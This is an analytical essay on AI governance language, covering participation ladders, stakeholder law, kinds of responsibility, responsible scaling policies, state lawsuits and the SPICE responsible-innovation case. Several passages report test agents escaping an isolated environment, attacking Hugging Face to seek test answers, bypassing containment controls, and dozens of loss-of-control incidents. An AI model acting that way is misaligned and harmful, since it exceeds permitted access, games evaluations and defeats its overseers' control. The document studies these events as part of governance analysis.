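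In the housing example, a leaflet about the new system would count as informing, and a survey of applicants would count as consultation. Giving two applicants seats on a board that the director can overrule would be placation. The city would reach partnership if it could launch the system only with the consent of a committee on which applicants held half the seats. The city could describe all four as "engaging stakeholders". Taylor and colleagues point out that consultation, the British government's usual method, is in the middle of the tokenistic rungs.

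Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation takes credit for participation that changes little or nothing. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of AI projects in which researchers tried to "fix" their participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which would put those projects near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder. As with safetywashing, low influence alone doesn't prove participation-washing. A developer who says "we surveyed 200 applicants and rejected most of their suggestions" is being honest about having consulted people without giving them power.

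Ajmani and colleagues adapted the ladder for AI, drawing on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Their version has three rungs: people should be informed, should be able to consent or refuse, and should have some power over the result. Each rung depends on the one below. If the company trained the housing system on applications from ten years ago, a past applicant who never learned of this would not be on even the first rung. If she learned of it from terms of service she had to accept in order to apply, she would be informed but have no real chance to refuse. If she could refuse but agreed, she might still have no say in how the system used her data.

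A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is not always fairer. If the city let current tenants vote on who could move in, it would give citizens control but might shut out newcomers and unpopular minorities. The ladder measures how much power participants have, so it doesn't determine who should participate or how much weight each person should get.

### Naming the participants and the method

Some developers have answered the criticism by stating whom they asked and how they combined the answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic trains its models with a list of principles that it calls a constitution. They used Polis, software that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and favoured statements with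 support across the groups. They then trained a model on the resulting principles.

A critic can dispute each of these choices. The participants were all American, although people elsewhere use chatbots too. A rule that favours agreement across groups protects minorities from being outvoted but tends to drop the questions people disagree on most. Anthropic also kept the final decision, which puts the exercise closer to consultation than to partnership on Arnstein's ladder. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its commercial models. But the critic can make these objections because the organisers published details that a promise to "align with stakeholders" doesn't include.

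Research on pluralistic alignment assumes that people disagree. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to handle disagreement. The model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's outlook on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a given population. These methods work well for a chatbot that explains housing policy, because each user can get an answer that suits her without taking anything from the others. They help less when the groups must share one outcome. If a city has one flat to allocate, only one household can have it, so the city could describe every group's outlook fairly and would still have to choose between them or draw lots.

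### The legal case for participation

The legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, argue that the people an AI system affects should have a role in governing it. They argue that AI often harms groups as well as individuals, and that laws built around individual privacy handle group harms badly. A person who shares her DNA with a company, for example, also exposes her relatives. People who live with a system may notice harms that its designers miss, and people long excluded from decisions have a particular claim to take part. Kaminski and Malgieri would combine participation with expert audits, regulators and individual rights, because they don't think it is enough by itself and want one safeguard to take over when another fails.

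Kaminski and Malgieri are as critical of existing laws as the sceptics are. Under the European Union's data-protection law, organisations assessing a risky project are supposed to seek the views of the people whose data they use, but the official guidelines suggest that a survey may be enough. Under other laws, companies "may" involve stakeholders or should do so "where appropriate". Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that obliges a company or public agency to follow stakeholders' recommendations. Participants will tire of giving advice if they learn that it changes nothing.

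Some official wording has become vaguer. A draft of the AI risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST, called for feedback from "external stakeholders" about a system's effects on individuals and society. The final version calls for feedback from people "external to the team", which would include a colleague from another department.

Colorado law is more precise, defining a "disproportionately impacted community" partly by census figures. A neighbourhood qualifies, for example, if more than 40% of its households have low incomes. The state's task force on facial recognition must include a member who represents such communities. Outsiders can check whether someone holds that seat, but it is much harder to check whether one person can represent so many different neighbourhoods or whether the other members listen.

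Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the weakness of these laws to the mix of people who support them. Community campaigners want the power to reject a technology, while companies and many regulators see participation as a way to manage risk. Both groups can support "stakeholder participation", much as Laclau would expect of an empty signifier. They argue that the alliance has mostly produced what the companies and regulators wanted, namely voluntary consultation about how to introduce a system, with little chance to refuse it.

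Kaminski and Malgieri propose ways to strengthen participation. Lawmakers could require it, pay for it and give participants access to independent experts. Companies could have to explain why they consulted nobody, as draft Californian rules proposed in November 2024, or report when they overrode an objection. Enough objections could trigger an investigation. The strongest proposal would let affected groups veto a system. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that under strict rules, small companies might struggle to comply and well-funded groups might capture the process to the detriment of vulnerable ones.

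They say less about how to settle disagreements among the participants. They mention majority vote, unanimity and consensus, hope that dialogue will bring people closer, and leave the choice of method to other researchers. Dialogue may well help. The families in the housing example might accept policy B after hearing what it is like to live with a serious illness in a fourth-floor flat. If dialogue doesn't resolve the disagreement, the city still needs a rule for choosing a policy from the table of preferences.

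Kaminski and Malgieri also want to replace the word "stakeholders". They would call the people a system affects "rights-holders", because these people already have legal rights, such as rights to privacy and equal treatment. A stake is an interest that a manager can weigh against other interests, whereas a right limits what the manager may do, however many people would benefit from ignoring it. For example, if a court found that policy C, which favours people with local jobs, unlawfully discriminated against disabled applicants, the city would have to drop C even if most applicants wanted it. Dropping C would also end the cycle, because only A and B would remain, and 65% of applicants prefer A.

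Rights would not settle every such case. Both remaining policies might be lawful, and the people with a recent illness would still lose the vote. They could argue that A violates their rights too, by making them wait behind healthier people, and the families could reply that they were promised a fair place in the queue. A judge who decided whose right was stronger would also be assigning weights, but would have to publish the reasons.

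## Responsibility: a promise about the future or an answer for the past

"Responsibility" can mean a duty to prevent future harm or a duty to answer for past harm. The second duty matters because a right is of little use unless somebody has to answer for violating it. Companies that develop AI sound as if they accept this duty when they call themselves responsible, but they can accept the first without mentioning the second.

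### One accident, four kinds of responsibility

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. Agents running on these models escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet connection and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general counts about 700 agents in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

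Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure something goes well. Before the test began, OpenAI had a duty to contain the agents, because it had chosen the models and built the environment. Hugging Face had a duty to protect its customers' data, and lawmakers arguably had a duty to set rules for such tests. Several parties can have such duties at once, and this is often sensible, just as a flat is more secure when both the street door and the front door have locks.

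Someone is blameworthy if they deserve criticism for what happened. This usually requires that they could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, of the danger. Suppose an engineer had warned that the test environment was not secure and a manager had run the test anyway. Both had a duty to contain the agents, but most people would blame only the manager.

OpenAI and the state of California disagree about blame for an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing "dangerous actions that no human directed", while the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions could be correct. A dog owner who leaves the gate open hasn't told the dog to bite anyone, but neighbours who had complained about the dog would still blame the owner.

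Accountability is the duty to answer for past harm and bear the consequences. It requires someone with standing to demand an answer, such as Hugging Face, its customers or a regulator. OpenAI owed them an explanation even if nobody at the company was to blame. On 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. Accountability also requires consequences, which may or may not follow.

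Legal liability exists where a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. It doesn't always coincide with blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it took great care to avoid, and a reckless company may owe nothing if no law covers what it did. A customer whose dataset the agents opened might deserve an explanation but have no financial loss to sue over.

If OpenAI's chief executive said "We take full responsibility" after an attack, he could mean that the company would prevent the next one, that it was at fault for this one, that it would answer questions, or that it would pay. Listeners might well assume he meant all four.

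### Seventy-five company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how AI companies write about these duties. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because these companies' chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's website for pages containing at least one of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They collected 25 documents per company from the top results, excluding duplicates, marketing and anything by outside writers. The collection, completed by July 2025, contains 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

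They used critical discourse analysis, which looks for ways that wording gives some people authority or makes their power seem natural. Two of the researchers drew up content labels, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations", tried them out separately on random samples and revised them. One of the two then labelled all 75 documents. They did the same for style, with labels such as "metaphors" and "cautious innovation", before the team compared the patterns across companies.

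All three companies wrote freely about their duties for the future. OpenAI promised to keep powerful AI "safe and broadly beneficial" and said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Anthropic promised to keep revising its methods as it learned from successes and failures. The companies also assigned duties to others. They said users should not trust a system more than it deserves and must obey lists of prohibited uses, and governments should act promptly and give guidance for particular settings. Google called responsible AI "a collective effort" that includes researchers, developers, users, regulators and citizens.

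De and colleagues found much less about who would answer for harm after it happened. In one passage, Google promised to "lead on and help shape" accountability, along with governance and regulation "that encourages innovation", but did not identify anyone who would face consequences. De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as diligent but leave the question of consequences largely unresolved.

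They see the same tendency elsewhere in the documents. OpenAI told readers that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which gives it some excuse in advance for failures after release. Anthropic compared testing AI with monitoring radiation at nuclear plants and test-flying new aircraft, although outside regulators oversee both industries. The companies supported regulation, including compulsory publication of risk policies, but Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible. Google accepted that leaving some decisions about the most contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic", but still thought that self-regulation, alone or together with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases.

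One of their quotations complicates the main finding, because in it Google does address who should pay. Google advised governments to be cautious about liability for AI and to change the general rules only after thorough research had shown that existing contract, tort and other laws had failed. Until then, whoever is liable under existing law would pay. This position suits Google, and it leaves a lot open because nobody yet knows how courts will apply those laws to AI.

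The study has other limits, several of which De and colleagues acknowledge. A search engine's ranking determined which documents they read. Since "responsibility" was one of the search words, its frequency in the results can't show that companies favour it. Other readers might interpret the same pages differently and find more accountability in them. De and colleagues also read only public texts, so they could have missed clear internal rules about who answers for an accident. Contracts with customers would be especially useful to study, because companies often use them to limit their liability.

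An airline's web page about safety probably doesn't explain who compensates the families after a crash, but few people would call the airline evasive, because the law on air accidents already covers this. The same omission by an AI company is more serious because the law on harm from AI is less settled.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

Researchers worried about catastrophic risks have also tried to give "responsible" a definite meaning. In 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, promoted the idea of a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means building larger and more capable models. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

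A developer describes a dangerous capability, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon to someone with only an undergraduate science degree. It then lists the protections a model with this capability would need, which might include filters that block dangerous requests and better defences against theft. The developer tests its models regularly, and if one reaches the capability threshold before the protections are ready, the developer has to hold it back. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well short of the threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

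The threshold is also meant to change a company's behavior long before a model reaches it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a retrospective by someone who pitched the idea with METR, calls the first goal a "forcing function". If a company has publicly declared that a future model would be unsafe without certain protections, it has a strong reason to start building them.

This is an unusually specific form of forward-looking responsibility. The original proposal also included some accountability, since one of its questions was how outsiders could verify that a developer was keeping its commitments. But the developer would write the commitments and decide what would happen if it broke them.

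### The dispute of 2023

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. A month later, Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, attacked the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023).

Most of Campos's objections are about substance. Like Khlaaf, he wants AI developers to start by setting a tolerable level of risk, as other dangerous industries do. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of at most once in 10,000 years. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that models in one of its risk categories were "unlikely" to survive and copy themselves outside its control. Campos points out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk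 badly or been unlucky. He also found no systematic search for dangers that the developers had not already thought of.

Campos was most troubled by what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system to stop less careful companies from getting there first. He suspected that every company would see itself as the white knight. He acknowledged that Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the clause.

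Campos also objected to the name. "Scaling" implies that the developer will keep building bigger models, although a safety test might show that it should stop. "Responsible" suggests to policymakers that the risks are under control. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that models in Anthropic's next risk category would cause human extinction, and their informal guesses were above 1% and as high as 5%. He argued that if nobody could rule out even a 1% risk, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name, but his serious proposal was "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

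Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that people who want to pause AI development must have some idea of what would justify resuming it, and that they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. He considered this a concrete request, whereas a call for a pause leaves everyone unsure what to do. He added that companies find it easier to accept limits on future models than on those they already sell. Hubinger hoped governments would turn the voluntary policies into law, and he accepted that the early ones would have gaps. Nobody yet knew what test could show that a model capable of taking control from people was safe, so he wanted companies to leave that part of their policies blank and say so.

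A commenter on Hubinger's post preferred the names "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling". The commenter's deeper objection was that a company that pauses "until" it believes its models are safe faces pressure to resume from the same competition that made it hurry. The commenter wanted companies to prove safety to an outside body before they continued.

Holden Karnofsky, another supporter of responsible scaling policies, was less enthusiastic about scaling than the name might suggest. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built transformative AI soon on their current course, and wrote that he would pause development worldwide if it were up to him. He saw the policies as a compromise that people with much lower estimates of the risk could also support, and thought regulation would have to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.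 He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Paul Christiano, who had also helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that good policies could dramatically reduce risk, but that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation.

The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. A defender who replied to Campos accepted that the existing policies were insufficient and complained that Campos had spent nearly the whole post proving it. The defender saw the real disagreement as political. Supporters expected weak policies to make stronger laws easier to pass, whereas Campos expected officials to copy the weak policies because their name and tone were reassuring.

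Other laboratories gave similar documents different names. OpenAI published a "Preparedness Framework" in December 2023, Google DeepMind followed with a "Frontier Safety Framework" in 2024, and Meta called its 2025 document a "Frontier AI Framework". None of these titles includes the word "responsible", although Google DeepMind's includes "safety".

### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, but the main change came in February with version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,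 which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

One threshold concerns models that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model be required to make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for this threshold is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and complete records of its critical AI development work.

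Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it clearly leads the field in building a model of this kind, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries many critics most. However, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

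Anthropic's firmest promises are about disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy. About once a year, outsiders must check whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. Outsiders must review a Risk Report itself only if it covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body Anthropic created to protect its public mission, asks for a review. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough for the company to proceed.

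Some of these promises pass the falsifying-event test, since anyone can notice if seven months go by without a Risk Report. A promise to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's protections is much harder to test. "Catastrophic risk" is also loose, because Anthropic uses the phrase in its "plain meaning" and deals separately with laws that define it by specific thresholds.

Elsewhere, Anthropic has tried to make its wording more exact. Readers noticed that its threshold of "doubling the rate of progress" in AI could refer to either progress in the technology or researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified that it meant two years' worth of progress in one year. It revised the threshold again in July and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

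The policy also includes public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One was to develop an internal method that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try to bypass its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports reaching this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

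Anthropic has judged its own lapses too. On a page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of the first year found the company had completed one round of tests three days late. It then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing had made the tests worse. That may well be true, and many companies would not have disclosed such a small breach. But a regulator who found a power plant's inspections running late would not normally let the operator change the schedule.

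Reactions to version 3.0 were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They welcome the extra transparency but note that it relies largely on self-reporting, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists a harsher criticism from Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give adequate assurance about risk.

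Anthropic has since made a more specific promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has not adopted one unilaterally. Using a model this way on the thirteenth day would break the promise, but outsiders would need access to the company's internal records to find out. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which could give METR that access.

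### Whether the label or the content drew the criticism

Anthropic kept the name in 2026 but changed the content, which makes it easier to tell whether critics were objecting to the name or the content. Calvin objects to the content. Most of Campos's objections would also still apply under a different name, since calling the document "Voluntary Safety Commitments" would not have given a probability for "unlikely". Khlaaf and West object to AI companies setting their own limits on public risk, so their criticism also applies to laboratories that avoid the word "responsible".

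Only one of Campos's objections depended on the label. He thought "responsible" would mislead officials who had no time to study the details. He based this on his experience of policy debates. Neither he nor the supporters who disagreed had tested how officials read the same policy under different titles.

The term "responsible scaling policy" has also come to cover a weaker commitment than it did in 2023. By ARC Evals' definition, such a policy specifies when it would be too dangerous for a developer to continue. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy meets this definition only in part, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. This looks like vertical concept creep, and unlike in most alleged cases, there are dated documents from before and after the change.

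Campos nevertheless got some of what he wanted. He had asked companies to admit that their policies were voluntary, to publish separately the measures they thought would be sufficient, and to promise to adopt those measures if their competitors did. Anthropic now does roughly all three. But it justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer shouldn't fall behind careless ones, which is very close to the reasoning Campos attacked as the white knight clause.

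### Andrew Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Some safety researchers distrusted the word "responsible", but the machine-learning researcher and educator Andrew Ng wanted it to replace "safety". He argued for this in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), after JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Ng compares AI to a laptop. People can use a laptop well or badly, but nobody campaigns for "laptop safety", because the harm comes from how the laptop is used. An aeroplane, by contrast, can itself be unsafe, since a badly built one may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. For Ng, "AI safety" suggests that the technology can be dangerous in itself, whereas "responsible AI" reminds people of their duty not to build harmful applications and to discourage others from using good products harmfully. His examples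 of harmful applications include deepfake pornography and unsafe medical diagnoses.

This account places the duty mainly on the people who build applications, and to some extent on everyone who can discourage misuse. It largely leaves out the company that trained the underlying model. But companies that make general-purpose products still have to answer for defects in them, as a laptop maker does when a battery catches fire.

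Khlaaf also thinks safety depends on how a system is used, but she keeps the word "safety" and asks for a safety assessment of each use. Ng's argument supports paying attention to applications, but it doesn't show that "safety" is the wrong name for what people should look for in them.

The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for Ng's comparison. OpenAI was testing the models when they did something it had not asked for, and no customer had applied them to a harmful purpose. This is closer to an aeroplane veering off course than to a person misusing a laptop. Ng could reply that running a hacking test in a poorly contained environment was an irresponsible application. That would fairly describe what Bonta alleges, but it stretches "application" to cover anything a developer does with a model, including testing it. Almost any harm a model caused would then count as the result of unsafe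 use rather than unsafe technology.

Ng also thinks the choice of words affects policy. He blames the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain for slowing European AI development without making anyone safer, and he expects talk of responsibility to speed up AI's benefits. He gives no evidence for either claim. If he is right that "responsible AI" makes people less inclined to regulate, the term has the effect that he wants and Campos fears.

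Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, also want people to talk less about safety, but for nearly the opposite reason. They study chatbots with human-like personalities, to which some users become deeply attached. They argue that calling the resulting harm a "safety" problem makes it seem like a malfunction or a user's mistake, to be fixed with a technical adjustment or a warning label. They see the attachment as part of how the product makes money, since companies can profit more from attached users. They want to talk about accountability instead, and to have outside bodies monitor companies and limit what they may gain from attachment.

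Ng believes that "safety" directs too much attention to the technology, while Maeda and Buening believe that it shifts too much responsibility to users. Both criticisms can be right about different people who use the word. The company documents that De and colleagues read describe technical safeguards and also give users instructions. Replacing "safety" with "responsible" would not settle who has to answer when the safeguards fail and a user ignores the instructions.

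### Taking promises to court

American officials have begun to treat companies' statements about safety as enforceable. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board after the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. According to MLex (2025), they told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. OpenAI says it owes its main duty to "humanity". State attorneys general can demand an answer from the company that an ordinary person can't, because they supervise charities.

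In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company put speed and profit ahead of its users' safety and falsely assured them that its product was safe. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to people who had used ChatGPT.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Public claims about safety would matter to a finding of deception, but a practice can also be unfair without any false statement. The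 FTC is demanding answers at this stage, and it would have to take further steps before either company faced a penalty.

California's suit, which Bonta filed on 16 November, challenges OpenAI's safety claims. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

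The phrase "constant oversight" is more useful to a prosecutor than "committed to safety". If agents were outside the test environment for weeks and nobody at OpenAI noticed, that would be strong evidence that oversight was not constant. American courts often dismiss vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on, so a company takes a greater legal risk by making specific promises than general ones.

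According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether this was misleading depends partly on how OpenAI had described the 27, because a company promises less by publishing "examples of incidents" than by publishing "all serious incidents".

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. His reply reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless. It does much less to answer the charge that the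 company described its tests inaccurately, since other laboratories' difficulties don't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

Bonta's office also uses the vocabulary of responsibility. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the office's claim that AI companies "bear the responsibility of doing so safely, transparently, responsibly", which is nearly circular. The next words, "in accordance with law", give the claim its force because they refer to rules that a judge can apply.

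The state relies on two of these. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it seeks up to $2,500 per violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, plus any profits from the alleged violations. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for every Californian who had received a false assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion.

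The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. A court that agreed could order the company to change how it tests its models. For this claim, the state doesn't have to show that anything OpenAI said was false, so it could lose every argument about what "strict control" meant and still win an order requiring some control over testing.

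## Responsible innovation: a research framework that became a slogan

Responsible innovation is an attempt to influence innovators while they are still deciding what to build and why, whereas a court order to change how a company tests AI usually comes after something has gone wrong. The phrase had a demanding meaning in European research policy before AI companies adopted it.

### Von Schomberg's definition

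René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, published a definition of responsible innovation in 2011. Von Schomberg's *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) describes it as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other" in order to make innovations ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

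Those adjectives are vague, so von Schomberg bases their meaning on European law. An acceptable product respects fundamental rights such as privacy and meets the EU's safety standards. A desirable one serves goals in the EU's treaties, such as equality between women and men.

Von Schomberg's main complaint is that regulators check whether a new product works, is well made and is safe, but leave the market to decide whether it is worth having. He wants public funders to consider that question too, and early. One of his examples is a Dutch system of electronic patient records, which cost 300 million euros over 15 years. The Dutch senate voted it down in 2011 because of privacy problems that its developers had tackled only late in the project. He calls that loss irresponsible even though the project had a legitimate purpose.

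Von Schomberg thinks such failures are seldom one party's fault, so he makes responsibility collective. Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who promoted the idea in Britain, also wanted to move away from ideas of responsibility "that look back". Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) observe in *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* that this redefinition works partly because it avoids questions of blame and liability. Scientists who would resist an inquiry into their mistakes may agree to a discussion about the future. But responsible innovation, even when practised fully, doesn't determine who answers for harm.

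### Four dimensions and one balloon

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed that responsible innovation has four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** innovators describe the effects their work might have, including unintended ones.
- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own assumptions and purposes.
- **Inclusion:** they deliberate with users, other stakeholders and the wider public.
- **Responsiveness:** they answer outsiders' questions and change course if necessary.

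They developed these dimensions partly through SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project that began in 2010. It studied whether spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth. Most of the work was modelling, but the engineers also wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre up and pump water to it through a hose. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), the lead scientist, Matt Watson, puts the amount at 150 litres, about two baths, released over a deserted field. The engineers wanted to see how the hose and balloon moved in the wind, because a full-scale system would need a hose 20 kilometres long.

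Ethical scrutiny of SPICE began late. Researchers had devised the project at a five-day funding event to which the organisers invited only two social scientists. One participant told Murphy and colleagues that wider ethical questions came up at the last stage, when the funders "realised what they'd funded". The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the project's three public funders, then withheld the money for the balloon until a panel had reviewed it. Owen developed the criteria and Macnaghten chaired the panel, which also included another sociologist, an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist and an environmental campaigner.

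The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. The balloon was safe and legal, so it passed the first two. An ordinary risk assessment would have stopped there. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) matches the other three criteria to the four dimensions.

For anticipation, the panel wanted the team to describe what the technology might eventually do and set up a way to revise that description as evidence came in. Two baths of water can't alter the climate, but particles in the stratosphere might damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall between regions.

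Reflexivity meant considering what the test was for. Macnaghten's slides describe the test in two ways, as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire and as Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. The review looks absurd under the first description and essential under the second. One of the scientists found the questioning so frustrating that an observer summed up his attitude as "this is not my job".

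The test of inclusion also required the team to find out what the public and interested groups thought. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports on workshops in which ordinary people spent a day and a half learning about and discussing the subject. Almost all of them would have let the balloon fly, but very few were comfortable putting particles in the stratosphere. Some asked why anyone would test the delivery system before knowing whether the method worked. The workshops didn't cover the views of campaign groups, businesses or regulators.

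Responsiveness proved the hardest. On the last three criteria the panel's verdict was "pass pending", which people interpreted differently. Watson wrote the next day that the team had passed, "pending some further effort". A panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the team would pass only if its further work was adequate. In September the universities involved announced that the balloon test would take place within months, citing the review as evidence that they were acting responsibly. Later that month an international coalition of campaign groups protested to the British climate minister. The EPSRC postponed the test, and in May 2012 the team cancelled it. The EPSRC then cited responsible innovation to justify the cancellation, less than a year after the phrase had been used to support the test.

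Watson gave three reasons for cancelling the test: no international agreement covered such research, there was a dispute over a patent, and by the time everyone had discussed these problems the results would have come too late to help the project. Hugh Hunt, the engineer in charge of the balloon, said that the EPSRC had not approved the test and that "we've had enough of waiting". The review therefore affected the outcome, because the funder controlled the money and used the review to delay spending it. But the panel never met again, so the best-known case of responsible innovation ended without a verdict. The case is also not an independent test of the framework's four dimensions, because Owen and Macnaghten helped run the review and then helped build the framework from it.

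### Politics, foresight and practice

Michiel van Oudheusden, in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), argues that frameworks like this one largely ignore power. They recommend deliberation but neglect its politics, whose values prevail, and what institutions do with the results. The SPICE project supports his argument. Most workshop participants would have allowed the test, while more than 50 organisations wanted it cancelled. The criteria required the team only to understand people's views, not to weigh them against each other.

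The patent is even better evidence for him. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names Hunt among the people who applied for it before SPICE existed. Watson says the team learned the details only a year into the project. Hunt replied that patents are normal in engineering and that any income would go to climate charities. That may be so, but none of the five criteria covered who would own the technology or profit from it, and that question was one of the reasons the test never happened.

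Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens raised a different objection in 2015, which Stelzer (2020) summarises in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*. They doubt that innovators can be as open with stakeholders, or have as much control, as the framework seems to require. They draw on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that early in a technology's life people can still change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. A woman in one of Macnaghten's discussion groups made much the same point about SPICE, saying that you could send water up one kilometre or two but wouldn't know the real effects until you had put something into the stratosphere.

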